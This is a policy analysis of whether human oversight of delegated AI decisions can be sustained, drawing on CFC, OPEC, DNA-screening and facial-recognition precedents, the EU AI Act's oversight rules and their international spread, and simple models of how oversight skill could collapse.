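None of these cases gives a leakage rate for delegated decisions or shows firms moving their AI systems abroad to escape a rule. The carbon figures are not a substitute, since they concern goods that are much harder to move.

Researchers could estimate leakage in a country that required an officer's signature on business loans. Suppose its banks make 10,000 fewer unsupervised loans a month after the rule takes effect, while lenders outside the rule, including foreign ones and the banks' own subsidiaries, make 5,000 more to the same kinds of borrowers. If lending records from a similar country without the rule suggest that 2,000 of those would have happened anyway, the rule caused the other 3,000, and leakage is 3,000 out of 10,000, or 30%.

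The researchers would need logs that record who decided each loan and how long the decision took. Otherwise they would count a two-second signature as restraint and overstate the reduction. They would also need to follow lenders for several years, because a bank may take that long to set up a subsidiary abroad. If the rule covered only banks above a certain size, the researchers could check whether lending moved to smaller banks, as production moved to smaller and dirtier firms under some carbon schemes.

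An AI developer could learn about switching sooner by requiring human signatures from a randomly chosen half of its lending customers for six months, and paying both halves to share their records of which models they used. If 10% of the restricted lenders moved their unsupervised lending to another supplier and 2% of the others did, the requirement would have caused about 8% to switch. The comparison would miss the effects of cheaper computing power or a rival's change of strategy, because those affect both halves alike. It would also underestimate switching under a permanent requirement, since some lenders would put up with six months of signatures rather than rebuild their software.

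## Industries where dominant producers held back

In some older industries, a few companies or governments controlled much of the supply of something risky or valuable, and some of them held back. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, eventually stopped producing them. Oil exporters set output limits but mostly exceeded them. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous material, but they compete with suppliers that don't. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped offering facial recognition to American police, who mostly bought it from other companies anyway.

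### CFCs

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974, two chemists suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile lobbied against early regulation.

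DuPont's customers acted first. In 1975, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large consumer companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The American government then banned CFCs in most aerosols, but European governments didn't. Maxwell and Briscoe give an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban.

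A producer can lose market share without any of its business leaking elsewhere. If a country makes 50 of the world's 100 tons and stops making 25, its share falls to 33% even if nobody else makes more. CFCs were also expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies mostly sold them near their plants. By the mid-1980s, however, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the ban's effect on total use.

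DuPont had found possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s but stopped paying for the research, because customers wouldn't buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were available. In 1985, British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and some of its staff expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. In September 1986, the company announced that it supported an international limit.

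By then the company also stood to profit from restrictions on CFCs. The chemicals earned little, partly because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity. The company expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few rivals could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop each one. Customers could bear the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would pay it only if governments restricted CFCs.

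DuPont therefore wanted a common rule and didn't want to stop alone. Its support depended on assurances that the treaty wouldn't favor European producers. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set out a freeze on CFC production and a 50% cut in use by the end of the century, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a company couldn't keep its customers in member countries by moving production to a non-member. Compliance was relatively easy to check because the industry had fewer than half a dozen major producers and already had a reliable system for reporting production.

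In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, but three weeks later the company announced on its own that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A scientific panel had just reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. But the Montreal Protocol had been signed six months earlier, and a DuPont vice-president had warned colleagues that other producers would announce a phase-out first if DuPont didn't. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production entirely by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change. *Regulatory Landscape*, published by Opteon, a refrigerant business descended from DuPont's, describes CFCs as phased out globally.

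*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how companies across the chemical industry also opposed a binding treaty, later supported it, and then raced to sell the substitutes. So the best-known success attributed to producer restraint came mostly from a common rule, although that rule would have been much harder to get if the largest producer had kept fighting it.

### Oil quotas

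The 13 members of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, produced about 40% of the world's crude oil in 2023, and Saudi Arabia alone produced about 13%, according to the Cato Institute (2023). The members agree on production quotas to keep the price up, but each is tempted to exceed its own, as in any cartel.

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan finds that OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members produce. He studied the period since 1982, when OPEC first adopted formal quotas, and reports in Good Authority that members exceeded their quotas 96% of the time. Countries also didn't slow their production when they joined.

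According to a commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the 96% is weak evidence by itself, because OPEC may set quotas low when it expects members to cheat. Colgan's finding that quotas hardly predict how members' production varies from month to month is more persuasive, according to the commentary. The commentary also says that Colgan doesn't deny that Saudi Arabia may support the price by itself.

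Saudi Arabia has more reason to cut oil output than a small exporter does. If either cuts output by 10%, the price must rise by about 11% for its revenue to stay the same. Saudi Arabia's cut would remove 1.3% of world supply, while the same cut by a country with 1% of the market would remove only 0.1%. Saudi Arabia is therefore closer to the position of the member in what Olson called a privileged group that has enough at stake to act alone.

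OPEC's members usually know who is cheating, because analysts track tankers and publish estimates of each country's output, but the members have no penalty for it. For years they forgave countries that promised to comply in future. OPEC+, a larger group that includes Russia, later told members that had overproduced to make up for it with extra cuts (Advisor Perspectives, 2024), but a government that ignored its quota can ignore those cuts too.

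Restraint also attracts new producers. The high prices of the 1970s helped pay for drilling in the North Sea, and those of the early 2010s helped pay for American shale oil. American crude production more than doubled between 2010 and 2019. OPEC would have lost customers to those wells even if every member had kept to its quota.

### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Someone with enough skill could use these orders to assemble a dangerous virus, so many suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. In 2009, five companies with about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to do these checks, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*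 reports that the consortium now has 36 members, still with about 80% of the market.

The members give up some money and speed. Checking a customer costs about $14 when a person does it, or $1.18 with AI assistance, according to a study cited in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that members risk losing customers who prefer faster delivery and fewer questions.

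Market share is a poor measure of what the consortium achieves, because an attacker needs only one company willing to fill an order. IFP, an American think tank, counts about 200 suppliers of DNA long enough to contain a gene. The consortium's 36 members make up at most about 18% of them. Some non-members also screen, but IFP's model suggests that screening does little until 50 to 60% of suppliers do it, and IFP's target is 80%.

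Even if 80% of suppliers catch every dangerous order, the result depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an attacker chooses among all suppliers at random. If he can order only once, he succeeds 20% of the time. If he can try five times and refusals have no consequences, he succeeds 67% of the time. If the first refusal leads to his arrest, his chance stays at 20%. Reporting suspicious orders can therefore matter as much as refusing them.

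IFP also wants attackers to be unsure which companies screen, but a public badge for careful companies would reveal this. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid.

There has been no agreed way to verify that suppliers screen effectively. IFP's researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and no one asked any questions. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on November 5, 2026, that will partly change this. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50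 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. A government agency will test the suppliers, and buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can still sell without screening. Bills in both houses of Congress could close that gap. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40% of the world's purchases. They think a rule for the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders, since foreign suppliers would have to follow it to sell there.

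By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, the European Union 11% and China 33%. Laws that bound only American and European suppliers would cover 36%, below the level at which IFP expects much benefit. Adding China would bring the total to 69%, so reaching 80% would still require suppliers in other countries. The EU may adopt its own rules in 2027. China has no national screening policy, although BGI and some other large Chinese suppliers belong to the consortium.

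### Facial recognition for police

In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, three of the largest American technology companies stopped offering facial recognition to police. IBM said it was leaving the market, Amazon announced a one-year pause, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police until there was a national law.

The companies that held back from selling facial recognition to police had little to give up. An analyst quoted in CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020) called them "not very significant players" in a market with more than 80 vendors. IBM's facial recognition business was already minimal, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*, and Statt's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition to police* reports that Microsoft wasn't supplying police at the time.

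Clearview AI, NEC, Cognitec, Ayonix and iOmniscient told CNN or stated publicly that they would keep selling facial recognition. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had access to Clearview's database of 3 billion images. One analyst called facial recognition the "bread and butter" of the specialist vendors, which made it much harder for them to leave the market.

Nobody outside the three companies checked whether they kept their promises, and the promises had gaps. Consumer Reports pointed out that Amazon didn't say it would stop working with federal clients such as the FBI. In 2021 Amazon extended its pause "until further notice", according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*. IBM later accepted a British government contract for a biometric system that includes facial recognition.

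More than six years later, the national law that Microsoft wanted still doesn't exist. Lawmakers have revived a bill that would require Congress to explicitly authorize federal biometric systems, as Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. In the same month, Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview when it asked to buy six accounts for missing-person investigations.

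The companies' announcements may still have helped the campaign for restrictions. Boston banned the technology the same month. But the protests that prompted the announcements also pressured the city's politicians, so the ban might have passed anyway.

### What made restraint work

Five conditions seem to account for much of the difference between these cases:

| Condition | CFCs | Oil quotas | DNA screening | Police facial recognition |
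|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | High for makers of the substitutes | High, but a higher oil price helps repay it | Moderate, with about 200 suppliers | Low enough for more than 80 vendors |
| Substitute for customers | Available at 5–10 times the price | Mostly other countries' oil | Screened DNA, sometimes with a delay | None from the companies that left |
| Visibility of breaches | High | High | Low without test orders | Mixed, since police contracts aren't always public |
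| State backing | A treaty with trade limits | Governments set quotas but don't enforce them | Partial, in full force from October 2027 | Bans in a few cities |
| Profit from restraint | Expected, once a treaty existed | For the group, but less than from cheating | None for most suppliers | None, though it cost little |
| Outcome | Production phased out | Members usually exceed their quotas | Attackers can still find suppliers that don't screen | Police kept buying from other vendors |

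The oil industry shows that being able to see breaches isn't enough if nobody punishes them. It also shows that restraint can fail even when it is profitable for the group, because each member compares obeying with cheating. DuPont, by contrast, compared selling substitutes under a treaty with selling CFCs without one, and the treaty prevented it from selling both for long.

These conditions also affect one another, so counting each as a separate point in favor of restraint would be a mistake. The substitutes became profitable only because governments restricted CFCs, and governments could do so more easily because the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years.

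The case for the importance of substitutes is a little stronger, because CFCs had several uses under the same treaty. Electronics manufacturers found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning, and they switched without waiting for DuPont's replacement. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners still needed a similar chemical, and their switch depended more on what the chemical companies could supply. The science and the treaty were the same for both groups. (The electronics industry's quick switch also cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, so a company that supports a rule in the hope of profit can be disappointed.)

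With only four cases, we mostly can't separate the effects of the five conditions. In the three years before DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, scientists found the ozone hole, environmental groups demanded cuts, American regulators threatened to act, and governments signed a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary, but we can't tell from a single success what would have happened without one of them.

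These cases are also famous, so they are a biased sample. People write about the Montreal Protocol because it worked and about OPEC because oil prices affect everyone. Hardly anyone writes about a trade association that discussed holding back and dropped the idea after one meeting, or about a company that quietly declined to develop something. A fairer test would start with a list of industries in which a few producers faced similar warnings of harm, record the five conditions before anyone knew the outcome, and then count how many producers held back and for how long.

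### The closest comparison for AI developers

If developers of the most capable AI models agreed to slow down, the closest comparison would be an oil quota. In both cases, a few producers control much of the supply, each is tempted to exceed the limit, and outsiders can expand to take their place. However, a new oil field usually takes years to develop, while the best open-weight models are only months behind the most capable models. Breaches would also be harder to detect than extra oil shipments, especially in research on algorithms.

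The comparison with DuPont is weaker because DuPont gave up a product that earned little and expected to sell a more profitable one. A developer that stopped training more capable models would be giving up the most valuable product it expects to sell, and no law creates a market for a replacement. A developer that was better than its rivals at making safer models might gain from a rule that favored such models. It would then have the same reason as DuPont to ask for the rule, and its rivals would have reason to be suspicious.

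DNA screening is a better comparison when developers keep selling their models but refuse dangerous requests. Like the audits in the White House Accord, such checks are easier for companies to accept than a limit on speed. Here too, a large market share doesn't rule out other suppliers, so if developers with 80% of the market refused every request for help with a cyberattack, an attacker could still download a capable open-weight model from someone else. The download wouldn't require an order, so there would be no refused order to report to the police.

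### The closest comparison for firms that use AI

Firms that deploy AI are more like the facial recognition vendors. In lending, for example, there are many banks, borrowers can apply to another one, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a loan officer read an application. Lending is also a bank's main business, so a bank that considers keeping its loan officers is more like NEC or Cognitec, which kept selling facial recognition, than like IBM, which had little to lose by leaving the market.

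The early history of CFCs is more encouraging for these firms, because Johnson Wax used the chemical and other users followed its lead. But Johnson Wax's customers were worried about the ozone layer and could easily switch to a different spray. A borrower who needs money by Friday has less reason to choose the bank with the slower process. Restraint by one firm is more likely to spread where customers want human judgment for themselves, as some patients and defendants might.

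Banks already have a substitute for unsupervised AI in officers who check the model's recommendations. If a proper check costs $100, it adds 0.05% to the cost of a $200,000 business loan and 5% to the cost of a $2,000 one. Like the refrigerant in a refrigerator, a check on the large loan may cost several times as much as the alternative but hardly changes what the customer pays. A law requiring checks only on large loans would therefore meet less resistance from borrowers than one covering every loan. Banks that had kept their officers would also gain from the law and might lobby for it, as DuPont did for the treaty. Their rivals would have to hire and train new officers.

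## Whether large jurisdictions' human-oversight rules spread

A law that made banks check large loans would directly affect only lending in the country that passed it. But if that country were a big enough market, the law might change lending elsewhere too, because an international bank might find it simpler to check loans the same way everywhere, and other governments might copy the law. This is *regulatory spillover*, in which firms or governments outside a jurisdiction adopt its rules. If oversight rules spread like this, one large government could achieve something close to a common rule without negotiating a treaty.

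### The Brussels effect

The best-known account of such spillover is legal scholar Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which argues that the European Union exports its standards without other countries' cooperation. Companies may follow EU rules outside Europe even though no law there requires it, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Foreign governments may also adopt similar laws, the de jure effect, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for them.

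In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), she gives five conditions for a jurisdiction to have this influence:

- Its consumer market is too large for global companies to abandon.
- Its institutions have the expertise and power to write rules and enforce them.
- Its government is willing to make the rules strict.
- The rules target something that can't easily leave. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can move.
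- Companies prefer a single standard everywhere to a different one for each market.

She thinks the last condition, non-divisibility, best explains why some rules spread and others don't. Two global companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so the strictest regulator decides for everyone. In other cases, a company could make separate versions of a product, but doing so would cost too much, or the company worries about telling some customers they get less protection than Europeans.

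Siegmann and Anderljung applied these ideas to the draft EU AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They paid particular attention to whether the cost of complying grows with each extra customer. Suppose an international bank makes 100,000 loans a year in the EU and 400,000 elsewhere, and that running two versions of its lending software would cost an extra $500,000 a year. If the EU requires automatic logs that cost one cent per loan, extending them to the other 400,000 loans costs $4,000, so the bank logs every loan. If the EU requires an officer to check every loan for $100, extending the checks costs $40 million, so the bank keeps two versions.

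With these numbers, the bank applies an EU requirement worldwide only if it costs less than $1.25 per loan, unless customers elsewhere would pay for it.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU requirements on record-keeping, risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity to spread, especially in medical devices, which companies tend to design once for the whole world. They thought human oversight requirements were less likely to spread, because oversight could require extra staff in every country and a company could meet some of the requirements with shallow changes made only in the EU. They also expected little spillover in credit scoring, because national or regional companies do most of it under local rules. For both reasons, a requirement for human review of loans is unlikely to spread.

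### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, policing, border control and the courts, along with AI in products such as medical devices. They also include systems that assess the creditworthiness of people, but not of companies, so the category would probably include a system that assesses a self-employed plumber for a loan but not one that assesses a plumbing firm.

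The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it safely and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The provider can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the deployer, the organization that uses it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

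However, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight has to be in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system works. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, needs separate confirmation by two people, with exceptions for police and border authorities. A bank might delegate most of its lending decisions and still comply by having one trained officer watch the day's lending, examine a sample and stop the system if something looks wrong.

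A bank also can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human officer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change the classification.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties six days before they were due to start on August 2, 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A bank could therefore buy a loan model in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and avoid the duties, though few banks would want a model that old.

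### Stop functions spread more easily than reviewers

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers a deployer outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A New York bank that assesses a borrower in Paris can't avoid Article 14's human-oversight rules by running the model in New York. But the bank already knows where its borrowers live, so it can still remove human officers from decisions about borrowers in Chicago.

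| Bradford's condition | Stop functions and logs | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Yes, for products sold worldwide | Yes, for decisions about people in the EU |
| Ability to regulate | Fairly strong, though technical standards are late | Weaker, because inspectors must judge how well people review |
| Strict rules | Yes, once the duties start | Partly, since most decisions need no individual approval |
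| Target that can't leave | Yes, EU customers stay | Yes, EU customers stay |
| One standard preferable | Often | Seldom |

Even the first condition is weaker than it looks. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU accounts for 5 to 20% of worldwide AI spending, so a company with most of its customers elsewhere may be willing to build a separate European version. They give the example of Tesla, which used a software update to cut back Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

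Companies can vary their use of human reviewers between jurisdictions even more easily than they can vary their software. Siegmann and Anderljung compare reviewers to content moderators, of which Facebook reportedly had between 15,000 and 35,000. The number of moderators a company needs grows almost in proportion to its users, so hiring them for Europe barely lowers the cost of hiring them elsewhere.

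Exceptions probably arise where one decision affects people in several places. If an employer ranks applicants from France and Brazil for the same job, it can't easily have a person read only the French applications. A lender seldom has this problem because it can approve each loan separately.

A stop function built for Europe could still help elsewhere. If a provider sells the same loan model to a bank in Chicago, the bank receives the stop function and the logs even if no officer ever uses them. Human review would then be easier for an American regulator to introduce later, because the provider wouldn't have to redesign the model.

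### What happened to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and is the usual example of the Brussels effect. Multinationals often found it more efficient to adopt GDPR-style standards everywhere than to manage different rules in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. But extending a privacy policy to another customer costs almost nothing, so GDPR's spread is weak evidence that rules requiring human reviewers would spread too.

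The GDPR's Article 22 is a better comparison. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company can automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

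Other governments adopted versions of this right, but some weakened the requirements for human involvement. Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally let people ask for a human to review an automated decision. Before the law took effect, the government removed the requirement that the reviewer be human, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. China's 2021 privacy law lets people refuse a company's fully automated decisions when those decisions have a major effect on them. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in 2025 to let companies automate most significant decisions, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

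A right to ask for review costs much less than a duty to review everything, which may help explain why it spread at all. If a bank rejects 50,000 applicants a year and 2% of them ask for human review, it pays for 1,000 reviews. At $100 each, these cost $100,000, while reviewing every rejection would cost $5 million. But the bank then needs very few officers, and a mistake that nobody contests goes unnoticed.

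### Oversight duties in newer AI laws

Few governments have copied the AI Act as a whole. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. It singles out Peru for having passed two AI laws, although analysts doubt Peru can enforce them. Canada's bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that includes a right to human supervision or review of high-risk decisions.

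South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, before the EU's own high-risk duties. It requires human supervision of "high-impact" systems, including those that screen loan applications, but the government promised not to fine companies for at least the first year. In the United States, Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, let people appeal some harmful AI decisions to a human where technically feasible, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. India also looks to the EU's human-oversight requirements for inspiration, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders*, but this doesn't yet oblige any company to comply with similar rules.

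Similar laws can arise without EU influence, because governments that face the same problem may reach the same answer. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with a more cooperative process in which the AI Act is one approach among several. That would still spread oversight, but the EU's decision would matter less to the outcome.

A copied law can also have little effect. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticizes the spread of EU rules to countries that adopt them for market access or political favor, with little regard for local conditions. A government that adopts an oversight law for those reasons may have little interest in inspecting banks. Siegmann and Anderljung found a precedent in the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. More than a dozen countries copied these rules, but the originals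 led to so few court cases in the EU that the copies may not have changed much.

### What companies do

There is little evidence on companies, partly because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't started. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds little sign of the Act in the privacy documents of companies that offer language models. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentions it. But companies are unlikely to state a commitment to human oversight in a privacy policy.

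Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies at overseeing their AI strategy. This may be spillover from the Act, but companies that choose to cite a foreign law are probably more careful than average and might have had the same practices without it.

Only 12.4% of companies worldwide have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those haven't worked out how to do it. That leaves about 7% with a policy they know how to carry out. The Act doesn't yet seem to have made human review of individual decisions common, even if it has changed how boards discuss AI.

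### Reviewers who defer to the system

Even trained reviewers may approve whatever the model recommends. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 45%, so expertise helped but was far from enough to prevent errors.

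Article 14 requires systems to help people remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough to overcome it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show which officer is responsible for a loan model, but not whether she has ever overruled it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. Regulators with small budgets will be tempted to use checklists, and if they do, companies will have little reason to pay for better oversight than a checklist can detect.

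This also means that the oversight most likely to spread may be the kind that does least to keep people in charge. A careful check costs $100, far more than the $1.25 at which the international bank would apply it everywhere, but a two-second signature costs only a few cents. The bank might well adopt the signature worldwide to have a consistent procedure or a good reputation.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

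Foreign companies and governments can also push a strict jurisdiction to relax its rules. The EU says it postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards weren't ready and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* argues that outside pressure also contributed. It cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after resistance from large technology companies, and notes that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had linked tariff relief to changes in EU digital rules. There was also support for the push among member states and within the Commission.

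Both explanations could be true. Companies can't easily comply with standards that don't exist, but a government under less pressure might have finished them sooner or enforced the law without them. The tariffs would penalize restraint, as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic did.

Bradford's fourth condition also looks weaker when investment is considered. European borrowers won't move abroad to get a faster loan, but an AI company can build its next office or data center elsewhere. Governments may give up some of their rules to attract that investment, even if every company would have complied to keep its European customers.

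So far, the EU has delayed its human-oversight rules without abandoning them. The July 2026 regulation did not change the wording of Article 14, but it weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. High-risk systems will still need competent overseers. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Governments that were thinking of copying the EU may see these changes and decide to wait.

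### Comparing the same companies inside and outside the EU

The start of the credit-scoring duties in December 2027 would let researchers measure spillover directly. They could study banks that lend to individuals both in the EU and in countries with no oversight law, along with similar banks that lend only in those countries. For each group, they would record how often a person examined a loan decision before the decision took effect, from a year before the duties began until several years afterwards. They would have to leave out older models that the EU exempts.

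Suppose human review rises from 40% to 90% of loans in the EU, and from 40% to 44% at the banks with no EU business. Subtracting the 4-point rise at those banks leaves 46 percentage points in the EU that are due to the Act. If the international banks also reach only 44% in the other countries, the Act has had no effect there. If they reach 67%, the Act has added 23 points there, and half of its effect has spread. The researchers could do the same calculation for logs and stop functions, which should spread further if Siegmann and Anderljung are right.

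They would also need to know whether officers were actually checking the recommendations. With the banks' permission, they could add some applications with obviously wrong recommendations to the officers' work, and cancel any resulting loan before money moved. If officers caught 60% of the errors in the EU and 10% elsewhere, the banks would have extended the sign-off requirement beyond the EU without the careful review. If officers caught 10% in both places, there would have been little oversight even in the EU, and so little that could spread.

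## Whether human oversight capacity can collapse past a threshold

Loan officers learn to catch a model's errors by handling applications, usually beside a more experienced officer. A bank that replaces its officers with software therefore removes the jobs in which the next officers would have learned. *Oversight capacity* is a society's supply of people able to check, correct and replace AI decisions, and every bank draws on it, including those that train nobody.

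Suppose a bank gives AI the simple applications it used to give trainees. It saves the trainees' salaries immediately and keeps its senior officers, so it notices no loss of skill for years. When those officers retire, it expects to hire replacements from other banks, but if those banks have done the same, there will be few people to hire. The remaining officers get less practice because they handle fewer cases. The anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe then reduces the number of trainees further.

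Capacity might decline steadily under this pressure, leaving time to change course, or it might hold up for years and then collapse. Which happens depends largely on how much new officers rely on serving officers for their training.

### Two illustrative models

Let S be the share of full oversight capacity that a society has, from 0 to 1. The two models below are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the numbers in them. In the first, which can be called the smooth model, capacity changes at the rate

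dS/dt = aS(1 − S) − dS

The term aS(1 − S) represents training. It grows with S because working officers teach new ones, and with 1 − S because low capacity leaves more vacancies to fill. The last term is the loss from retirement, dismissal and lack of practice, where d is the share lost each year. Training balances losses when S = 1 − d/a. With a = 1, capacity settles at 84% if d is 0.16 and at 74% if d is 0.26. If d falls again, capacity recovers, as long as somebody is left to teach.

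In the tipping model, a trainee needs a junior post as well as a teacher. If both become scarcer in proportion to S, training depends on S²:

dS/dt = aS²(1 − S) − dS

Apart from zero, capacity now stays constant only where aS(1 − S) = d. With a = 1 and d = 0.16, that happens at S = 0.8 and S = 0.2. The higher level is stable because training exceeds losses after a small drop. The lower level is a tipping point, since capacity shrinks to zero if it falls below 0.2 but grows back to 0.8 if it stays above. S(1 − S) is never more than 0.25, so with a = 1, training can't offset losses at any level once d exceeds 0.25.

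| Capacity lost each year (d) | Smooth model settles at | Tipping model settles at | Tipping model collapses from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 91% | 90% | 10% |
| 16% | 84% | 80% | 20% |
| 21% | 79% | 70% | 30% |
| 24% | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| 26% | 74% | 0% | Any level |

When losses are low, the two models give nearly the same result, so a society with plenty of skilled people can't easily tell which one applies to it.

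The collapse can also be slow. If d rises to 0.26 when capacity is 80%, capacity in the tipping model falls to 60% in about 7 years, to 40% after another 32, and to 20% after 15 more. During those 32 years it falls by little more than half a percentage point a year, so a government could easily mistake this for a new stable level.

### How many banks must keep their officers

Suppose d is 0.10 when no bank delegates, and each of the ten banks adds 0.02 by delegating. In the smooth model, each bank that keeps its officers raises long-run capacity by two percentage points, however many others do the same, even if none do.

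In the tipping model, seven delegating banks bring d to 0.24, and capacity settles at 60%. An eighth brings d to 0.26, and capacity collapses. The minimum effective coalition is therefore three banks, as in the earlier threshold game.

Three banks are enough only if they start early. For capacity to recover from a level S, d has to be below S(1 − S), which shrinks as capacity runs down:

| Capacity when restraint begins | d must be below | Banks that must restrain |
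|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 0.25 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.09 | All ten are too few |

During a wait for a common rule, the required coalition would grow from three banks to eight, and after that even a rule binding all ten would come too late.

### Reversing a collapse

Returning to the old conditions may not bring the officers back. Suppose d rose from 0.16 to 0.26, capacity fell to 15%, and the banks then brought d back to 0.16. Capacity would keep falling, because 15% is below the tipping point of 20%. To reverse the decline, the banks would have to cut d below about 0.13, lower than where it started. Even if they stopped dismissing officers, some would still retire, which limits how far d can fall.

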